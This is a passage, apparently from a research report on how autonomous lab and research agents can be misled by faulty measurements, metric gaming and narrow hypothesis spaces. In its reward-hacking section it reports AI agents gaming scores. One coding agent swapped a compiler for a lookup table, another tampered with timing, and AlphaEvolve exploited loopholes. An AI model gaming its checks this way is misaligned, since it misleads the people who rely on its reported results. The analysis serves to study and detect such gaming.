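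The dispute over identification is harder to resolve. The builders say that for each of the 36, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. The critics had said that at least 40 of the original 43 patterns were open to the opposite interpretation. Part of the disagreement comes from the builders' decision to count disordered versions. The re-analysis also used the original X-ray data, so it can't settle cases in which X-rays barely distinguish the alternatives. It took place outside the A-Lab's experimental loop, and no later A-Lab experiment had exposed the four doubtful identifications.

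The corrected paper says that the software is generally reliable about the main compound in a sample but may not identify mixtures conclusively. That may be good enough for choosing the next recipe, but it is far from enough for announcing a new material, where the whole claim may rest on one small peak.

### Whether software now reads the patterns better

The A-Lab's group has since built a tool that addresses one of the main criticisms. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of known compounds and reports all those that fit the data about equally well. If the group hopes it has made a solid solution, the program can compare that explanation with the less exciting possibility that the ingredients are still separate.

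The first test of Dara used 20 mixtures of purchased powders, so the right answers were known. Dara identified all 20 from eight-minute scans and 18 from two-minute scans. Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18 and 16. The second test used 20 reaction products from the A-Lab, which are messier than the powder mixtures. A human expert accounted for every peak in 16 of these, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7.

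The second test is less informative about accuracy. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their analyses were not independent, and an explanation can account for every peak and still be wrong. Dara and the expert also failed on the same four samples, perhaps because these contained compounds missing from the databases. Still, the result suggests that software can now do much of the routine work of a human analyst.

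Other tools have appeared since. *MatDiffract* (2026) reports tests of automatic identification and refinement on 875 measured patterns. A common cause of failure is that a real sample's peaks lie slightly away from their positions in the database. The program in *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) allows for this by slightly changing the size of the unit cell before it tests the fit.

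*topas-editor and TopasAiD* (2026) describes an AI system that analysed three samples of ancient pigments. It found peaks that none of the listed pigments explained, identified them as quartz, searched the literature to see whether quartz was plausible, and added it to the analysis. Five repeat analyses gave almost identical results. This shows that the program is consistent, but it would also be consistent if it missed the same things every time.

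The A-Lab now uses measurements somewhat differently. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2026) had it search for solid materials that conduct sodium ions and might be useful in batteries. They treated the materials as solid solutions from the start, so disorder was part of the design. In one early test, the desired structure made up only about 53% of the sample. The software found germanium and zirconium in the impurities, which was a reason to use less of both, but the unit cell of the desired structure was a reason to use more zirconium and hafnium. The next recipe cut germanium sharply, increased zirconium and hafnium, and produced a single compound.

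Over 78 trials, the campaign produced 18 promising compositions. Purity improved in some of the tests even when the X-ray software had missed minor impurities. An imperfect measurement can still guide a search, as long as its errors don't consistently push the search in the wrong direction.

### When people misread a robot's result

A robot chemist at the University of Glasgow provides a useful contrast, because its software detected only whether a reaction had occurred. In *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2018) gave the robot 18 chemicals to combine in pairs or threes, for a total of 969 possible mixtures. After each experiment, a program compared the mixture's spectrum with the sum of its ingredients' spectra, and recorded a reaction if the two differed enough. A chemist had trained the program with 72 labelled examples, and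 it classified mixtures correctly 86% of the time.

Chemists identified what had formed in the most interesting mixtures by hand, a step the robot did not attempt, and they reported four new reactions. Chemistry World quoted the group's leader, Lee Cronin, as calling one of the molecules "really strange and unexpected". In June 2019 the group corrected the paper. *Author Correction* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2019) reports that they had misidentified one of the four products, compound 22. The corrected paper describes it as an azepine, a molecule built around a seven-membered ring that contains nitrogen.

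The mistake did not affect the robot's conclusion, since a reaction had still taken place. The measured mass of compound 22 agrees with the corrected structure to within about two parts per million, but the mass could not show how the atoms were arranged, as with the extra ring that the Liverpool robot missed. The chemists had obtained X-ray structures for two of the other products. So human interpreters can make this kind of error too, and an extra measurement may help a person as much as a machine.

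### Faults before the sample reaches the instrument

Even a correct reading will mislead an agent if the sample isn't what the agent thinks it is. Powders absorb water from the air, for example. If 5% of a powder's weight is water, a robot that weighs it perfectly will still add 5% too little of the active ingredient every time. In the A-Lab's attempts to make CaCr₂P₂O₉, part of the phosphate evaporated in the furnace, so the ingredients didn't react in the proportions the robots had weighed out.

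Other errors change over time. Chen and colleagues point out that reagents age and room conditions vary, so an agent whose model assumes a fixed relation between recipe and result can get worse as a campaign goes on. Suppose that a diffractometer drifts so that its purity readings rise by half a percentage point a day, and that an agent starts at 800 °C and raises the temperature by 10 °C a day. After 16 days the drift will have raised the readings by eight points, and the agent will probably attribute the rise to the heat. If it had tried the temperatures in random order, the drift would have looked more like noise. If it had also measured the same reference sample every morning, it could have detected the drift and subtracted it.

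Robots also break down. Over a year and a half, the A-Lab's stations had an average exception rate of about 3.9%. Many such faults are easy to notice. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets a message, Scientific American reports. The student can often check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. These faults delay the work but needn't mislead the agent. A fault is more dangerous when it leaves a measurable sample behind. If a dispenser clogs and delivers half the intended amount, the diffractometer will still produce a good pattern, and the agent may blame the recipe for the result.

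In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can spot robot faults from images. They built a simulated chemistry laboratory and deliberately caused its robots to fail, for example by loosening a grip or leaving out a step. They recorded more than 20,000 attempts at over 70 tasks. The models received a series of frames from each attempt and had to identify whether anything had gone wrong, and when.

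| Model and setting | Correctly said whether the attempt failed | Found the right moment |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general models, familiar settings | 47–60% | 6–16% |
| Specialised model, familiar settings | 91% | 77% |
| Specialised model, new objects in new scenes | 71% | 41% |

The general models did little better than chance on the yes-or-no question. GPT-5.4, the most recent, scored 52%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may understate what a general model can do now. The specialised model did much better, but its performance dropped in unfamiliar surroundings. All its training data came from the simulation, so a real laboratory would be even less familiar.

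Wang and colleagues also let the specialised model supervise simulated robots and suggest corrections. Success rates rose in all eight comparisons, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. The largest gain was in pouring, from 32% to 48%. But each comparison used only 25 attempts, so a gain of 4 points means one extra success. Even with corrections, the robot failed more than half of its pouring attempts, so it is far from ready to work without supervision.

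A model with 91% accuracy could also raise mostly false alarms in a laboratory where faults are rare. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 operations go wrong and that the model is 91% accurate on both good and bad ones. It would catch about 36 of the faults and raise about 86 false alarms, so only 30% of its alarms would be real. At 71% accuracy, the share would fall to 9%. This may be acceptable if a false alarm only makes the robot weigh a vial again, but not if a person has to respond to each one. For many faults, a simple sensor would probably work better than a camera. A balance under the vial can detect whether the powder arrived, and the A-Lab's dispenser already has one.

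### What repetition can remove

The usual remedy for an unreliable measurement is to repeat it. Averaging the results shrinks random errors but not a systematic error, which goes the same way each time, as in the earlier example of biased purity readings. But whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the laboratory repeats.

Suppose the robots make m batches from one recipe and scan each batch n times. Some of the error varies from scan to scan, some varies from batch to batch, and some, such as a fault in the diffractometer, is the same throughout. The average then has

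expected squared error = b² + σ_batch²/m + σ_scan²/(m × n)

where b is the constant error and the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the others. With b = 4 percentage points, σ_batch = 6 and σ_scan = 3, the same 20 scans can give quite different results:

| How the laboratory uses 20 scans | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 scans of one batch | 7.2 points |
| 4 scans of each of 5 batches | 4.9 points |
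| 1 scan of each of 20 batches | 4.3 points |

When someone scans a single batch 20 times, the peculiarities of that batch are a systematic error. They become a random error once the laboratory makes more batches. Similarly, using powder from several suppliers makes the effect of one supplier's impurity vary, so it can be noticed, and repeating the work in another building does the same for the effect of the furnace. But no number of scans or batches in one laboratory will bring the typical error below the constant 4 points.

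Some errors persist however many laboratories repeat an experiment, because they come from the method. If a thousand laboratories made Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and scanned it with X-rays, none would have good evidence of whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered. Close agreement among their X-ray patterns might even make the wrong answer seem more certain. Only a measurement that gives different results for ordered and disordered atoms would help.

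### A test with known answers

The A-Lab makes several grams of each sample. If any of the 36 disputed powders still exist, another laboratory could measure which elements each compound contains and look for atomic order by neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. These tests would show how many of the original identifications were right, but not how reliable a newer agent is.

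To test whether an agent interprets its measurements correctly, researchers could run a blind trial on samples chosen to be hard to identify. The target compound would have formed in 100 samples, and something similar in another 100, such as a disordered relative, a mixture of known compounds, or a compound with the same structure but different elements. The researchers would also plant faults in some of the experiments, such as a damp powder, a half-blocked dispenser or a slowly drifting detector. The agent could order any measurement or repeat experiment that the laboratory offers, and would have to name the compound or say that it can't tell. Experienced chemists would do the same task with the same instruments and budget. The researchers would judge both against reference measurements that neither had seen.

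If the agent accepted none of the 100 decoys, we could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 3% of decoys of that kind. Chemists could then stop checking its identifications for that class of material, provided it hadn't simply refused to answer whenever a sample was difficult. The trial should also include a group of agents restricted to X-ray diffraction. If these failed and the agents with more instruments succeeded, the A-Lab's problem was mainly a lack of measurements. If the agents failed even with every instrument available while the chemists succeeded, the experiments would not have replaced the chemists' judgement.

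## Whether a rising score means a better result

A usually accurate measurement can still mislead an agent that tries to maximise it. The agent tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That candidate may be the best, or it may have had a lucky reading, a side effect that raises the score, or a defect that the score doesn't measure. Metric gaming, which computer scientists usually call reward hacking, means raising the score without improving the target quantity, whether or not the agent intends it.

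### The luckiest of a thousand

Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 candidate enzymes once each. Each score is the enzyme's true value plus a random error. The true values and the errors both follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a top score of about 4.6. Because true values and errors vary equally, each accounts for half of the top score on average, so the winner's true value is only about 2.3.

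If the laboratory averages *n* readings of each candidate, a candidate with average score *y* has

expected true value = y × σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_error²/n)

With four readings each, the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The top score falls to 3.6, but the winner's true value rises to 2.9.

| How the laboratory uses its readings | Total readings | Top score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
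| 1,000 candidates, once each | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 candidates, four times each | 4,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 250 candidates, four times each | 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

The plan with the highest top score finds a worse enzyme than the other plans. With 1,000 readings, the laboratory would find a better enzyme by testing 250 candidates four times each than by testing 1,000 candidates once, but an agent that judged plans by their top scores would choose to test 1,000.

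The laboratory can also measure the winner again and use only the new reading, which will be 2.3 on average. The first reading was biased upward because the laboratory chose the candidate for its high score. A Bayesian optimiser with an accurate model of the noise discounts high scores automatically, but an agent that only records its best score so far does not.

*Enhancing a de novo enzyme activity by computationally-focused ultra-low-throughput screening* describes a screen of 522 randomly changed variants of an enzyme for the Kemp elimination, a reaction that chemists often use to test designed enzymes. The top ten looked at least about twice as active as the original, but when the researchers purified and retested them, only one was a real improvement. Luck may not explain all of the other nine high scores, since cells that make more of the same enzyme can also look more active.

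A lucky result can also carry over into later rounds, as in GPT-5's cloning experiment. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², an AI system that rewrites its own code and keeps any version that beats the best so far. They warn that it runs the same risk. One version it kept had a new rule for avoiding lucky winners. The researchers replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never changed a choice, because it lowered the scores without changing their order.

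### When a side effect raises the score

If errors are purely random, a larger search still finds better candidates, though their scores exaggerate how good they are. A larger search may not find better candidates if some have a fault that raises their score every time. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 enzymes gain 5 points from a side effect. The winner will nearly always be one of those ten, with a score of about 7.2 and a true value of about 1.1. The laboratory would have done equally well by testing only ten ordinary enzymes. Taking four readings of each enzyme would raise the winner's true value only to 1.4.

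Such side effects can be strange, as an experiment with electronic circuits shows. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Layzell wanted a frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A computer connected the transistors through programmable switches, measured each circuit's output and bred new designs from the best ones.

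Ten transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, and rewarding only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise, so that the search could make early progress. In 10 of 20 runs, the computer then found an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some circuits that scored well produced only a weak signal with a fluctuating frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which metal tracks on the circuit board picked up. These circuits scored well because the radio signal was steady for the two milliseconds that the scoring system sampled.

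Some other circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because current flowed through it to ground. The oscilloscope was part of what the researchers were measuring, so adding an instrument doesn't always provide an independent check.

Bird and Layzell consider the radio an achievement because the circuit had acquired a sensor that nobody designed. They argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, where the programmer decides in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the circuit. That is a problem for anyone who expects physical experiments to keep an agent honest, because a search can exploit influences in a real laboratory that nobody has listed, even without any intention to cheat.

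In directed evolution, biologists make many variants of an enzyme, keep the best, and repeat. *Directed evolution strategies for improved enzymatic performance*, a review from 2005, quotes the field's "first law" as "you get what you screen for". Biologists who want an enzyme that stays folded when hot, for example, often heat each variant and then test how active it is. An enzyme that unfolds in the heat but refolds as it cools can pass this test. The review describes a more direct method, which tracks unfolding through the protein's fluorescence.

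### The drug that may have protected its own test

Drug screening offers a well-documented example. In some genetic diseases, a mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so cells make a protein that is too short. *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons* describes a screen of about 800,000 compounds for one that would make cells read through the signal. The researchers used cells carrying a gene for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, with a stop signal inserted. More light was supposed to mean more read-through. The screen led to PTC124, later called ataluren. It was active at 10 micromolar or less, while gentamicin, an antibiotic from a family of drugs that cause read-through, had no effect at 100 micromolar.

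The light depends on how much luciferase is in the cells, and in a steady state

amount of enzyme = rate of production × average lifetime

Read-through raises the rate at which cells produce complete firefly luciferase. But PTC124 also binds to the enzyme, and the review *Ataluren* explains how this could have produced the extra light. Cells make a little complete luciferase even without a drug, and if PTC124 stabilises it, the enzyme builds up. Tripling the enzyme's lifetime would increase its amount as much as tripling read-through.

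A different reporter enzyme is a better check because PTC124 is less likely to stabilise it too. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues found no read-through in a range of other tests, described in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)* (2013). *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor* (2017) reports that gentamicin and a related antibiotic restored the activity of a different luciferase, from the sea pansy, but PTC124 did not.

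The drug may still have a real effect as well as a misleading one. Roberts (2013), in *A Read-Through Drug Put through Its Paces*, calls the later reports of its benefits patchy, but the original researchers had also seen benefits in mice with muscular dystrophy. In 2022, *Ataluren suppresses a premature termination codon in an MPS I-H mouse* reported read-through with another reporter enzyme. The firefly test was still poor evidence of a real effect, because the light could increase with no extra read-through.

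### What the score leaves out

A score can also be accurate but incomplete. *Promiscuity‐Guided Enzyme Evolution via Substrate Multiplexed Screening* (2026) points out that most directed evolution tests enzymes on one starting material, even when chemists want an enzyme that works on many. Researchers have found that some enzymes from the middle of a campaign worked better on other materials than the final enzyme did. Nobody knows how often this happens, because people find out only if they retest the earlier enzymes. Conditions can matter too. In GPT-5's work on protein synthesis, the ranking of recipes changed with the reaction vessel.

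The most direct measurements of this problem come from optics. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tested language-model agents on three tasks:

- Beam shaping: spread laser light into a chosen pattern.
- Structured-light reconstruction: project patterns onto an object and work out its shape from how they appear to a camera.
- Interferometry: reconstruct differences between light waves from the bright and dark fringes they make when they overlap.

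The agents worked in simulations of the instruments, called digital twins. At each step, an agent could, for example, project another pattern or change the reconstruction method. Agents always saw a score, and some also saw residuals, which measure how far the data depart from conditions that a valid result should meet. Xu and colleagues separately compared the result with a reference that no agent saw, such as the object's true shape.

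In structured light, a residual can help an agent recognize when a higher score isn't a better result. Suppose the score is the share of the image for which the software reports a depth. An agent changes the pattern and the score rises from 70% to 85%, but all the new depths come from a shadow where the stripes are too faint to read. Judging by the score alone, the agent would see an improvement. If it also had a residual measuring the share of the image with unusable depths, it would see that figure rise too, say from 5% to 20%, and know that it had gained nothing. The software can calculate this residual from the brightness of the stripes, without knowing the object's shape. These numbers are invented, but Xu and colleagues found the same problem, with coverage rising while the number of valid depths did not. In beam shaping, the score could rise as light moved outside the intended area.

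The main comparison used 90 problems and 7,486 valid decisions. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max were tested under every condition, while Claude Opus 4.7 was tested in a smaller, separate comparison. The table shows the percentage of decisions that raised the score without improving the physical result.

| Instruction to the agent | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid action | 23.6% | 0.9% |
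| Give priority to an immediate rise in the score | 39.0% | 1.9% |

Xu and colleagues ignored rises small enough to be normal variation between repeat measurements, so chance probably explains little of the difference. The difference also persisted when they changed the thresholds for counting a rise or an improvement.

Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes, since an action might raise the score now and improve the result later. But the agents with residuals also did better in the end. On 270 further problems, they reached the target and stayed there 75.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best of four alternatives. In one alternative, a kind of placebo, the agent received numbers that looked like residuals but were unrelated to the experiment.

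In another test, the researchers simulated the agent's chosen action and five alternatives from the same situation. In structured light, agents that saw only the score picked the best of the six actions 2% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice, so the score was worse than no guidance. Agents given residuals picked it 34% of the time. The test covered only three groups of structured-light problems, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

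Xu and colleagues tried adding one number that combined all the residuals. An agent can tell from such a number that something is wrong, but not what to fix. Adding it cut misleading gains from 39.5% of decisions to 11.6%, while separate residuals cut them to 2.3%.

A simple fixed rule that used the same residuals but no language model needed only about one percentage point more of the experimental budget. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the residuals, which people had designed. This supports using machine checks that experts design in advance, but not removing the experts.

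### From the simulation to real instruments

Xu and colleagues then ran procedures chosen in the digital twins on three real instruments. For structured light, they tested three set-ups six times each and used a laser scan of the object as the reference. The agent's procedure needed fewer projected patterns than a standard method in all three set-ups. In the main set-up, it used 60.0% of the available projections on average, compared with 95.8% for the standard method.

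The other two instruments provided less evidence. In beam shaping, the target spot size was 0.50 on a scale set by the physical limits of the instrument. The achieved spot size was 0.59 in simulation and 0.67 with the real beam. In interferometry, the reconstructed image had a correlation of 0.96 with the reference.

These tests show that the procedures worked outside the simulation. They don't show how often an agent would game a score on a real instrument, because the researchers fixed each procedure beforehand and sent no residuals from the hardware back to the agent. A digital twin also contains only the faults its programmers put in, so an agent working in one could not have discovered anything like Layzell's radio.

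This method suits optics because physicists know in detail how light should behave. Chemists can write some residuals too. If the products and leftovers in a flask appear to contain more carbon than went in, at least one measurement is wrong. But a wrong structure with the right atoms would pass that check, and chemists may not know every condition that a new compound should satisfy.

### What happens when the experiment is a program

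Research agents that work only on computers have the same problem, and hidden tests make it easy to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to a whole operating system. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which used the features together. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones.

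In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine. The agent instead ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

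Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which seems too broad if the term suggests cheating, since some of these programs were just unfinished. Either way, the score misleads anyone relying on it. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points for one database task, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler.

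*InferenceBench* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to make a language model run faster. The agent reported an implausible 6.4 nanoseconds per token because it had interfered with the timing. The benchmark also tested whether the model still answered questions correctly, and the model passed with 122 right answers when it needed 121.6. This accuracy check worked, but it did not test whether the timing was valid.

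An agent that cannot edit the scoring program can still cheat. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to raise a score, cannot change the code that does the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used it for more than 2,300 experiments. One said that when the system seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". One reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. An AI critic caught many common loopholes before a run began, but others appeared later, and the mathematicians had to find and close them.

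Srikanth and colleagues' self-rewriting software system kept new versions of its agent according to scores that the agent never saw while it worked on a task. They then tested the agents on a different kind of problem, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. Reward hacking fell from 55% of cases with the first agent to 32% with the last, compared with 39% for a human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the last agent hacked in about three fewer than the human-built one. The researchers don't know which changes produced the improvement.

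### Are physical scores harder to game?

Periodic Labs claims that measured properties are "hard to hack". This is right about tampering, as long as the agent can't alter the instrument's data or the program that analyses them. An agent can't redefine the weight of a crystal on a balance the way it can redefine the length of a list. But if it writes the analysis code, it has much the same opportunities to tamper as the agent that interfered with the timing.

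Physical experiments are also slow, which limits the search for exploits. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a side effect that fools the test. An agent that tries 500 candidates at random has about a 5% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 100,000 almost certainly will. Automation weakens this protection. The firefly screen was large enough to find very rare compounds, and a modern robotic laboratory can run more experiments in a week than that screen did in total.

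Side effects may be a bigger problem in a laboratory than in software. A programmer can read the scoring program, but nobody can list everything in a room that might affect a circuit. Hidden tests for software also cost little, while a laboratory may need a slower and more expensive instrument to get a trustworthy reference measurement.

Having a person judge the result doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robotic claw and chose those where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Like the agents in the optical experiments, the people had needed better information.

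We can't tell from the published rates whether physical or software scores are safer, because the studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues counted individual decisions in a simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared test scores, and Srikanth and colleagues counted finished programs.

The dye-mixing robot would be well suited to a fair comparison of real and simulated experiments. Agents would try to match a target using readings at three wavelengths, while the researchers recorded the full spectrum and hid it from them. Some agents would use the real robot, some a simulation of it, and some the real robot with permission to edit the analysis code. The researchers would count how often the three-wavelength score improved while the match to the full spectrum did not. If this happened as often on the real robot as in the simulation, physical measurement would offer no protection by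 itself. If it happened much more often when agents could edit the code, restricting their access would matter more than whether the experiment was physical. Comparing campaigns of 50 and 5,000 mixtures would show whether longer searches make the problem worse. The longer campaign would take about 17 days at the robot's reported speed.

### Using a withheld reference

A reference stops being a fair test once a laboratory uses it to pick the best candidate. Srikanth and colleagues compared their agent's rewrites on the same hidden scores, so a version could have won by suiting those particular tasks. They therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks they hadn't used in the selection. A laboratory that used the same ten reference samples to choose among a hundred versions of its agent would also need fresh samples to measure how good the chosen version was.

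The reference should also cover results other than the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a laboratory checks its 20 highest-scoring materials with a slower, more accurate instrument and finds that they are worse than their scores suggested. Lucky readings alone could explain this. Measuring the 20 again with the original instrument should remove the error due to luck, and any remaining difference between the instruments points to a side effect or a missing condition. Checking 20 randomly chosen materials with the slower instrument would show whether the original instrument is wrong about all materials or mainly about those the agent selects.

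When an agent works on an unsolved problem, the laboratory may have no trusted answer to withhold from it and use to check its result. The laboratory can then test the agent only on problems that people have already solved, and has to assume that the agent's scores are no more misleading on the new problem.

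## Whether a loop can find out that its hypotheses are wrong

An agent can have accurate measurements and a score that nobody has gamed, and still reach a false conclusion. The true explanation may be missing from its hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can consider. Even a program that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can't choose an explanation that nobody gave it. An agent may also keep its explanation after the results have contradicted it. A language model may do this even though it can think of new explanations.

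### The least wrong hypothesis wins

Suppose a reaction's true success rate is 0.5. The laboratory's software compares only two hypotheses, rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and initially assigns them equal probability.

A success is twice as likely under 0.6 as under 0.3, so each success doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After 100 trials with 50 successes, the odds are

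(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ = (8/7)⁵⁰ ≈ 800

The software is now 99.9% sure of a rate that is wrong, and more trials would make it surer.

With enough data, Bayesian updating favours whichever hypothesis makes predictions closest to the truth. Statisticians measure the distance between a true rate *t* and a hypothetical rate *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(t, q) = t ln(t/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

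The distance from 0.5 is 0.020 for the first hypothesis and 0.087 for the second. On average, each trial raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of the first by the difference, 0.067. If the true rate were on the list, its distance would be zero and the odds would come to favor it. But the odds only compare the hypotheses with each other, so they can't show that both are wrong.

Comparing the predictions with the data gives a sign that the hypotheses may be wrong. If the rate were really 0.6, we would expect 60 successes in 100 trials, and the chance of 50 or fewer would be only 2.7%. A result that low is a reason to doubt the rate, though not proof against it. More trials increase both this doubt and the software's confidence.

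| Trials | Successes | Odds for 0.6 over 0.3 | Successes expected at 0.6 | Shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 800 to 1 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 630,000 to 1 | 120 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 200 | 400 billion to 1 | 240 | 4.1 |

This is a simple version of a posterior predictive check, which tests the predictions of the hypotheses that survive updating. A program could easily run one after every batch. But the check finds discrepancies only in the quantity it compares. If the reaction worked 60% of the time overall, but nearly always in the morning and seldom in the afternoon, a check of the overall rate would miss the difference.

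The A-Lab's hypotheses had a gap of this kind, because the database that supplied its targets contained no disordered compounds. Leeman and colleagues think two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the ordered crystals that the database predicted. The A-Lab counted a target as new if it was missing from a standard database of known crystals, but that database also leaves out many disordered compounds. If the disordered version isn't among the candidates, an ordered crystal with almost the same X-ray pattern can easily be chosen as the best match. Checking the predicted pattern would have helped with Mg₃NiO₄, where a peak was missing, but not with compounds whose ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns.

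### Looking only for confirmation

Leeman and colleagues also warn against positive testing, which they define as looking only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. In a classic 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, and tested it with triples like 8, 10, 12. These triples fit both the guess and the actual rule, so people could not learn from them whether the rule was broader.

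*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at the first attempt, though 21 did eventually. Those six had tried about 1.8 number triples that did not fit their guess for every one that did, while the others had tried about one for every four that fitted.

Positive testing can expose a hypothesis that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. Suppose an agent believes that its oxide forms only between 850 and 950 °C. If the oxide really forms anywhere above 700 °C, every experiment inside the agent's range will succeed, and only an experiment outside it can reveal the error. But if the oxide forms only between 880 and 920 °C, a run at 860 °C will fail and reveal the error. The psychologists Klayman and Ha made this distinction in 1987. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses it to test language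 models on problems where the obvious first guess is always too narrow.

Twelve models each played 100 games in which they had to discover a hidden category. In one game, the model saw the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and the category was "animals" rather than something narrower, such as "vertebrates". The model could propose other sets of three and learn whether they belonged. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For models that don't reason at length before answering, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none solved more than 41% of the games.

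Jhaveri and colleagues gave models number puzzles like Wason's and found that changing the instructions helped them solve more. In one condition they told the models to try a triple with an opposite property, and in another to work out two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. On average, these instructions raised the success rate of six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. But success depends on more than negative testing. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of three Qwen models, the models solved more puzzles even though they chose a larger share of confirming tests.

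### Explanations that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has a more general worry, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later scientists accepted, even when the evidence at the time supported it just as well. Darwin, for example, thought heredity worked through particles that parts of the body send to the reproductive organs. He seems not to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. If past scientists often missed the best alternative, today's scientists probably miss some too.

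Duhem's problem was that a failed prediction doesn't show which belief to give up. Stanford's problem can arise even when no prediction has failed, because the accepted theory and one that nobody has thought of may predict the same results for every experiment so far.

Unconceived alternatives are a poor argument for keeping human reviewers, who can't think of them either. They are also less of a problem for routine laboratory work than for fundamental theories. Chemists already knew about traces of palladium, disordered crystals and by-products with similar peaks, but the people or programs that interpreted the results overlooked these explanations. A system that has read most of the chemical literature has a good chance of suggesting them.

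### Ways to look beyond the list

The simplest remedy is to give some probability to "something else". In the reaction example, we could add a third hypothesis under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If all three hypotheses start with equal probability, the new one is about as probable as the hypothesis that the rate is 0.6 after 100 trials with 50 successes, and about 220 times as probable after 400 trials with 200 successes. This works because the third hypothesis covers every success rate, including the true one. But a program can't calculate how well "some other cause" predicts an X-ray pattern unless somebody specifies the cause.

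A laboratory can also run experiments meant to turn up anomalies. The usual way of choosing informative experiments won't do this. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe the standard measure, the expected information gain, which in this report's notation is

EIG(a) = H[p(w)] − E( H[p(w | a, y)] )

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about *w*. The formula scores an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty among the hypotheses on its list. With two equally likely hypotheses, that uncertainty is 1 bit. After the 100 trials above, it is 0.014 bits, so no further experiment can score higher than that, even though both hypotheses are false.

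An experiment has zero expected information gain if all the agent's hypotheses predict the same result. For example, they may all predict that no product will form if the robots leave out one of the powders. If product formed anyway, that result would refute every hypothesis, but a laboratory that chose experiments only by expected information gain would never run the test. Laboratories should therefore reserve some of their runs for negative controls and for conditions far from those they have tried.

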